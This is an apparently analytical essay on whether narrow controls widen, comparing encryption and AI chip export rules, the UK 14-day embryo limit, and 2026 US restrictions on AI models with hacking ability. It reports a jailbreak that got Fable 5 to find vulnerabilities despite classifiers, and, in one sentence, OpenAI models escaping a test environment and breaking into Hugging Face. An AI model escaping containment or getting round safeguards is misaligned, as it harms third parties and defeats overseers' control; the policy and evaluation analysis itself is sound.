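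Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing power counts as significant above a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres are counted together. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence for that work.

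The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS issued the rule without first seeking public comment, but people can comment for 60 days afterwards.

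### Did the chip controls creep?

Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues that the chip controls did expand, and that officials never settled what counted as advanced technology. The October 2022 rule set the threshold at chips made with 14- or 16-nanometre processes, although leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres, which allow denser and more powerful chips. Officials first concentrated on chips for training the most capable models. They changed the limits after Nvidia met them, and later targeted a chip valued mainly for inference. The Biden administration also named biotechnology and green technology as major security concerns. On Triolo's account, the "small yard" of restricted technologies therefore came to include the supply chains for wind turbines and batteries.

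Gertz also thought by the end of 2024 that the "small yard" of controls was no longer small. He expected the incoming Trump administration to apply at full force the tools that Biden's officials had hesitated to use broadly. The November 2026 rule fits that forecast fairly well, but the decisions on the H200 do not.

Officials describe the changes as closing loopholes, and BIS (2026) presented the remote-access rule as a way to stop people getting round existing restrictions. There is a good case for this view. The 2022 rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power for advanced AI, but they could get much the same power by buying an A800, using a foreign subsidiary or renting a server in Malaysia. Leaving those routes open would have put companies that followed the spirit of the rule at a disadvantage to those that did not.

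The October 2023 changes and the remote-access rule were justified, if the test is whether the original reason for a control supports extending it. The H20 decision is more doubtful. The chip was a minor concern if officials wanted to prevent China from training the best models, but an obvious target if they wanted to limit China's use of AI altogether. Worldwide licensing went further, because it covered buyers in dozens of countries that nobody suspected of passing chips to China. Taking a share of Nvidia's revenue had nothing to do with security, so it was scope creep in the control's purpose, even though it came with looser limits on what Nvidia could sell.

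The two readings are difficult to separate because the goal of "as large of a lead as possible" doesn't limit which chips to restrict. Any chip that helps a rival reduces the lead, so the same goal supports restricting each less powerful chip in turn. People who accept that goal will see each extension as carrying out the original policy, while people who thought the aim was to deny China a few military technologies will see it as creep. A reason that names a particular harm, such as AI models learning how to make a pandemic virus spread faster, leaves less room for this disagreement.

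Advocates of openness can point out that BIS extended a hardware control to general-purpose AI models within 27 months, at least on paper. This fits well with Volokh's account of how a first step can make the next one cheaper. BIS already had licensing staff, lists of countries and a legal category for advanced computing, so it could write a rule on model weights without building a new agency. But the same officials exempted open-weight models, and their successors scrapped the rest of the rule before it took effect.

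### Embryo research: a line that held

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Researchers could now study embryos outside the body. In 1979 a US advisory board proposed that such research should stop 14 days after fertilisation. In 1984 a British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit. Parliament adopted it in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which makes it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for longer.

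Embryo research was already lawful before the Act, with only voluntary regulation, and the Act let it continue up to day 14 under licence. The slippery-slope fear was therefore different from the one in AI: opponents of embryo research expected the limit to loosen, whereas the fear in AI is that controls will tighten. The case is still useful because Parliament set a limit between the positions of people who wanted no such research and people who wanted much more of it, and both groups had reasons to push against it.

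The Act bans keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by day 14 at the latest. The streak is a band of cells from which the body's layout develops. The Warnock Committee linked this stage to the beginning of an individual, since an embryo can no longer split into twins afterwards. Others cared more about pain. The central nervous system begins to form at around 22 or 23 days, and Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of 17 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) notes that people have never agreed on why the primitive streak matters morally. The law didn't require that agreement, because legislators can vote for the same limit for different reasons.

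Warnock explained in 2017 that the committee had chosen a limit in days because a limit based on stage of development would be harder to enforce. A scientist accused of breaking a stage limit could claim that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and each case would need an expert investigation. But everyone can count to 14, and an inspector can check the laboratory's records. Warnock accepted that the limit was partly arbitrary, since the committee had a biological reason for choosing a number close to 14 but could have picked a slightly different one.

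The committee also had to consider what Parliament would accept. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, wrote that it was no good recommending a law that could never pass or that nobody could enforce. A fixed limit helped to get a law passed. When members of Parliament raised the prospect of experiments on developed fetuses, ministers could answer that the bill banned such experiments.

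Parliament kept control of the 14-day limit. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), can license research before day 14 but not beyond it, however valuable the research. Courts also have little room to change the limit. In 2001 Parliament showed it was willing to loosen other parts of the law by adding to the purposes for which researchers could use embryos, but it did not change the 14-day limit.

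For most of this period, though, nobody could have broken the rule. Warnock wrote that before 2016 no one had kept an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days, and that most survived only three to five. In 2016, one team in the United States and another in Britain grew embryos for almost two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* says both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, while the American team followed an international norm.

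Calls to change the rule began almost at once. Warnock believed the scientists who said that even two or three more days could teach them a great deal, but still opposed an extension. Opponents of embryo research could now argue that the limit had lasted only because nobody could reach it, and scientists would seem to prove them right if they asked for more time as soon as they could use it. Asking might also lead to a new debate in Parliament, which might endanger everything gained since 1990. Warnock thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope, and that researchers should first make full use of the days they had.

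Pressure to extend the 14-day limit has grown since then. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a 28-day limit. In November 2024 the HFEA proposed extending the British limit too, by letting researchers apply case by case to continue for up to 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

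The HFEA saw evidence that the public would support an extension if regulation was strong. The campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. Both could be right, because people with strong views are more likely than others to respond to a consultation.

The law has not changed. Laboratories now destroy some embryos that they could keep alive longer, because the embryos have reached the legal limit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which is reviewing the rule. The council's web page *Public dialogue*, updated in December 2026, invites people to consider possible futures for the rule. The limit has therefore lasted about ten years since researchers came close to being able to grow embryos to that point, which tests its strength better than the 26 years before that.

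Researchers can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and British embryo law does not cover them. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to ban implanting these structures in a person or an animal, but opposes regulating them as embryos. It says that a legal interpretation treating them as embryos has effectively halted this research in Australia. The Australian rule widened because someone had to decide what counted as an embryo, and a rule about "pathogen data" or "biological models" could widen in a similar way.

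### Why the outcomes differed

| | Encryption exports | AI chip exports | Embryo research in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Key length | Chip performance, then also owners, places and remote use | 14 days, or the primitive streak if earlier |
| Who can move it | President and agencies | President and agencies | Parliament |
| Substitutes abroad | Many | Few at first, then more from China | Few |
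| Organised opposition | Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups | Chipmakers and some allied governments | Anti-abortion groups against research, many scientists against the limit |
| Courts | Ruled against the government, but no final appeal decision | Little part | Little room to intervene |
| Technology reached the line | By 1995 | Within months | 2016 |
| Outcome | Mostly gone by 2000 | Wider than in 2022, despite retreats | Unchanged |

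A clear limit was not enough to make a control stable. Officials could check the length of an encryption key as easily as inspectors can count the days of an embryo's development, and the 2022 chip thresholds were so precise that Nvidia could design chips to fall just below them. But the encryption and chip limits became outdated as technology improved. A 40-bit key protects less as computers improve, and a chip that was exceptional in 2022 becomes ordinary, whereas an embryo at day 14 is at the same stage of development in 2026 as it was in 1984. Limits based on a changing technology need regular revision, and every revision reopens the argument about where they should be. A threshold for training compute would have the same weakness.

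Foreign substitutes help explain why encryption controls shrank while chip controls grew. Foreign companies could copy a published encryption method, but nobody could easily copy Nvidia's chips or the machines that make them, so American chip restrictions remained somewhat effective. Triolo argues that the controls have since sped up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which may eventually weaken the controls. Other countries' rules supported the limit on embryo research. Almost every country that specifically permits such research has some version of the 14-day rule, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, so a British scientist would gain little by moving abroad. Open-weight models are closer to encryption in this respect, since developers in several countries make them.

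Whether opponents could safely ask for change also mattered. Software companies wanted looser encryption rules and had little to lose by saying so. Embryo researchers who asked for a looser limit risked reopening the question of whether their work should be legal at all, and their opponents could not be sure that a new debate would produce a stricter law. Caution on both sides helped preserve a limit that neither would have chosen. The two AI camps have not reached a similar truce, perhaps because each still thinks it can win.

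American officials could tighten or loosen the encryption and chip rules without a new law, and repeatedly did both, while only Parliament could change the 14-day limit on embryo research. Advocates of openness might therefore prefer to put a targeted control in a statute that gives no agency the power to extend it, although a mistaken rule would then be harder to repeal. Courts matter less than the encryption case might suggest, because Bernstein won when industry and much of Congress already wanted the controls removed, and nobody knows whether his victories would have been enough without that support.

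The three cases appear here because they ended differently, so they cannot show how often narrow controls widen. Even if they were a random sample, one widening in three would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 per cent for the true rate. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. If each of the six features listed above the outcome in the table had only two possible values, there would be 64 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them.

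The answer also depends on what counts as widening. Encryption controls shrank overall, but in 1997 people had good reason to expect a domestic ban on strong encryption. Chip controls widened once or half a dozen times, depending on whether closing a loophole counts as a new control or a repair to the old one. None of the three restricted a single hazardous ability the way a rule on pandemic-virus data would. Encryption and computing chips are used across the whole economy, so their controls were much broader from the start.

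## US controls on models with hacking ability in 2026

The US controls of 2026 began with concern about one ability, breaking into computers. By the end of June, federal officials were influencing when two companies could release general-purpose models and who could use them first. Officials had also abandoned some wider plans, so both those who see targeted controls as a stable compromise and those who see them as a way station can find support in what happened.

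### From Project Glasswing to a withdrawn order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It said the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. About 50 organisations used it through Project Glasswing to find and patch flaws in their own software. Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, restricting its hacking ability this way also restricted access to all its other abilities.

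White House officials soon objected, on grounds of national security, to Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos. They also questioned whether the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government, a concern unrelated to keeping the model from attackers.

Officials were also discussing much broader measures. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House might give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before they went on sale. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them.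 Meanwhile, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

A draft executive order followed, but the White House withdrew it in May. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, relayed press reports that the draft required a 90-day review of the most capable models before release. The White House did not confirm those reports. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied President Trump directly against the draft. If these reports are right, industry opposition made the eventual order much weaker, an outcome that advocates of openness would hope for but do not usually predict.

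### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the new version on 2 June, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about resilience to cyberattacks. It directs agencies to strengthen government networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse where the government and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Another section directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

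The part about releasing models works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
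3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. Developers can decline to take part at any step.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left agencies to work out the criteria for a covered frontier model by 1 August. It warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, so it is unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or the help promised to states and local authorities.

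Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what that section authorises, and the order's general provisions leave intact any powers that agencies have under other laws. Just Security argues that even without the clause, the order could not lawfully have created a permit system, because the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department already had statutory power to control exports, and it used that power ten days after the order.

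### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Fable's main extra protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous hacking. They block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which could come from an attacker or the program's owner. Anthropic also added a safety margin by blocking some requests that were probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the classifiers would block requests from more legitimate users.

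Some users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Because of the safety margin, a narrow jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thought that probably no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

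Anthropic therefore built a targeted control into Fable 5 that restricted hacking but left contract drafting and biology homework available. The government's first compulsory restriction was about whether that boundary was good enough.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

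The directive came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix the flaws, and said the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known. Unlike the first statement, the company's longer account on 30 June mentioned that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

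Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same help from other models. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result and chose the comparisons.

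The government's public explanation was much less detailed. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. That fear has some basis even if Anthropic was right about the Amazon findings, because a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable, and Anthropic itself expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, so officials may have thought they had already tried a milder measure.

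Anthropic and the US government were already in dispute before the June directive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to permit every lawful use by the Pentagon, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity, which he said had eventually convinced the government that the model was very dangerous.

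Whatever the motive, nationality was a poor basis for controlling this hazard. Under the directive, a British hospital's security team would have lost access even though an American criminal could have kept it. Ball also found it odd to bar the British from American models while allowing advanced chips to go to China.

#### How the government lifted it

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove describes as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

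By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had recalled a product over safeguards that its own specialists rated highly.

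Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments, some of them continuing older work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase broad enough to cover more than hacking.

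Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would add almost nothing to what existing tools can do. The scale could give officials a reason not to intervene over minor jailbreaks, although the companies drafting it have an interest in a high threshold for intervention.

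The government still had influence after the directive ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials about which other American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5. In April, it had been choosing partners under its own programme.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of de facto licensing

On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a preview limited to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who the partners were, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted them. The government would have had much more power if it could reject partners than if it was only told who they were.

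Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The Lawfare account puts the end of the restrictions on both companies about a week earlier, in June.

Critics called the result de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the preview, argues that the June order created an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, agrees that the programme is voluntary in name only. Conner accepts that no single step amounted to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He argues that the steps amounted to licensing in combination, because officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when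 the public could have it, and every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Conner also describes how a president could abuse such a system. The government could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. Both cases are hypothetical, but such abuse would be hard for anyone outside the process to detect.

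The term "licensing" is only partly accurate. OpenAI waited for permission, and a company that did not wait had reason to fear a directive, but a licensing system normally tells applicants what they have to show. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, complained to Politico of an opaque, "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Both main examples date from June, before the agencies had written their framework, so they are good evidence of how officials behaved without settled rules but weaker evidence of how the framework has worked since.

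### The August framework and its exemption

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and showed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the next day. It did not plan to publish the framework, so the available accounts come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. These accounts differ on an important point.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes a narrower test of whether a model has state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. This test matches the June order. Under the version in Axios, officials might be able to cover a model for its abilities in biology,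 but the order's hacking benchmark gives no basis for doing so.

The government's review would last up to 30 days and involve officials from several agencies. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Ramkumar expected the framework to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or Musk's SpaceX, whose models were less advanced. Companies could still decline the review, but industry executives thought this would be risky in case safety problems emerged afterwards.

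The framework exempted open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Advocates of openness had feared the opposite. The exemption covers the models whose release is hardest to undo. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Mitchell does not report that he asked for the exemption.

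At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering whether to end the exemption for open-weight models. A week later, WIRED reported that the change was almost certain. A White House official expected to add open models within months, once they matched Mythos-class models or GPT-5.6, according to *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized WIRED's report.

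Officials gave WIRED two reasons. The first was the risk from more capable models, which had become vivid in late July when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second was that businesses might avoid open models, even cheaper ones, if only closed models could get the government's approval. Some officials feared this would discourage American companies from making open models, but they also recognised that a 30-day test could slow those companies down.

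The secrecy drew objections from left and right. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Secrecy also favours companies that took part in the meetings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the people most affected by a change in the exemption knew least about it. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly when unreleased models caused harm, although Hugging Face had just suffered such an incident.

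The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The WIRED report is the latest detailed account of plans for open-weight models. Unless the government announces a change, a developer outside the discussions has no document to check. Of the four tests, the framework most plainly fails this one.

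### The House chairs and Chinese open-weight models

The framework also could do little about models from abroad, because a voluntary review works on companies that want the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

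On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had spent seven months investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The chairs compare the spread of these models with that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into another product.

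Hacking is one alarming part of their case. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. The developer estimated that someone could remove Zhipu's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies, but the list restricts sales to those companies and doesn't stop Americans from downloading their models.

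The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their first group of recommendations covers building an American alternative, and they do not treat openness itself as the problem. In September Congress had also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

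The report draws the line by who made a model rather than by what it can do. Some of its reasons, such as dependence on a Chinese supplier, would apply even to a model that could not hack. But a rule based on origin would restrict a Chinese model and not an equally capable American open-weight model, and a criminal abroad could download either.

### Creep, hazard or executive discretion

| Measure | Models covered | Force | What followed |
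|---|---|---|---|
| Plan reported in early May | All new models | Undecided | A narrower draft order |
| Draft order in May | The most capable models | Reportedly a mandatory 90-day review | White House withdrew it |
| Order of 2 June | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | August framework |
| Directive of 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compulsory | Government lifted it on 30 June |
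| Request to OpenAI in June | GPT-5.6 | Informal | Government cleared a broad launch in July |
| August framework | The most capable closed models | Voluntary | Officials expected to add open-weight models |

Scope creep explains only part of this sequence. The government's broadest plan came first, and Anthropic's own restriction already covered a whole general-purpose model, whereas a slippery slope starts with a narrow control that later grows. Volokh's point that a first step makes the next one easier does help explain the directive. The Commerce Department could act three days after Fable's release because it already had export-control powers and staff to use them.

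The clearest sign of creep would be a change of purpose. The June order bases its threshold on hacking, so covering a model for some other "national security risk" would go beyond the order's rationale. Adding open-weight models would be justified if they could hack as well as the closed models already covered, since nobody can withdraw them after release. But officials told WIRED they wanted to put open and closed models on an equal footing in the market, and that commercial reason could justify reviewing open models that pose no unusual danger.

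A second reading, closer to the nonproliferation camp's, is that the hazard was in general-purpose models from the start, so controls began there rather than spreading to them. This explains well why officials ended up controlling the release of those models. Finding a flaw to fix it starts with the same work as finding one to exploit it, which is why Fable's classifiers also interrupt ordinary debugging. Officials had no separate hacking model to restrict, whereas in biology they might be able to restrict a model trained on virus data.

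But the hazard does not explain the form the restrictions took. The government barred all foreigners from using Fable for anything, then accepted a better classifier for one kind of request. Its August framework exempted open-weight models, although in September a Chinese open-weight model reportedly matched the ability that had caused the alarm in April. How far hacking ability has spread between models is a separate question, but a policy based on the hazard would at least have required the government to assess that spread in both open and closed models.

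The third reading is that the important change was the growth of executive power, which would have happened wherever the boundary was drawn. The directive did not depend on the order's benchmark, threshold or 30-day review, so a more careful definition of "covered frontier model" would not have stopped it. A request was enough to delay OpenAI's launch. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes retaliation a plausible motive for the directive, but retaliation does not explain the whole pattern well, because OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon and still had to delay.

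This reading explains the events of June best, though "any boundary" is an overstatement. A law that required officials to publish their reasons and allowed a quick appeal to a court might have changed what they did, and members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to the lack of a fair and transparent process set by statute. A narrow definition gives advocates of openness little protection if officials can act under a broader power.

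Officials' discretion also made the controls easy to withdraw. The government lifted the directive after 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of its preview. By contrast, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it.

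## The argument that narrow controls miss the main threat

US officials dealt with hacking in 2026 by restricting whole general-purpose models. In biology, a government could instead restrict specialised models or virus data and leave ChatGPT and Claude alone. Many people find that attractive. Advocates of nonproliferation think it is exactly what is wrong with the idea, for these reasons:

1. General-purpose models already have the hazardous abilities, or soon will.
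2. They reach far more people than specialised tools do, and they help novices most.
3. They can operate specialised tools for people who could not use those tools alone.
4. Therefore a control confined to specialised tools leaves most of the risk.

Much of this argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They write that AI's challenges are "far too broad, and far too serious, for piecemeal measures". They expect AI to let small groups carry out attacks that once required a state's resources, such as the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

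Their case depends on whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. They would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it gives attackers a catastrophic advantage. They put engineered pathogens in the second group because a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They also include attacks on power grids and water systems, which may run for years on unpatched software because operators cannot shut them down or the software's maker has gone out of business.

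Hendrycks and colleagues would track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft, and have AI companies check who their users are. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This ban is a targeted control because it names one hazardous capability, but it would apply to general-purpose models. They reject piecemeal measures, but they also doubt that traditional licensing would suit AI, because good safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers partly liable for serious misuse instead.

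### Two ways to cede ground

A narrow control could leave the main threat unaddressed in two ways. It could cover so little that most attackers never need anything it restricts, or accepting it could make a broader control politically harder to win.

If a control covers too little, the obvious remedy is to keep it and add another, so only the political claim gives an advocate of nonproliferation a reason to vote against the control.

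The political claim is plausible. A legislator who has just passed a law on virus data may feel that AI and pandemics are dealt with, and companies that won an exemption will defend it. But *Superintelligence Strategy* does not test this claim, and no published study seems to. A good test would compare similar legislatures to see whether those that had adopted a narrow rule were more or less likely to adopt a broad one later. Volokh's mechanisms suggest the opposite of the claim, since a first control can make the next one easier to adopt. Advocates of openness fear that a narrow control will lead to a broad one, while some advocates of nonproliferation fear that it will prevent one, and they cannot both be right about the same control in the same legislature.

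The historical evidence only weakly supports the political claim. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. The narrow rule replaced the broad one, but the broad one might have failed anyway. The chip controls, by contrast, expanded. And when US officials exempted open-weight models from their framework in August 2026, they were already discussing ending the exemption.

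Researchers can more easily study whether a narrow control covers too little, because they can test what the models do and how much the models help people.

### Hacking

The first premise is well supported for hacking. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

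OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, which would still be alarming. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

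The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra against a real company would face the obstacles that the test left out. But the test is good evidence of what the model can do without safeguards, which is what matters for open-weight models that reach the same level. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

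Other tests also show a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI had said in August it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

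Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a more mixed account of Mythos Preview, the model that started the alarm. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a software flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

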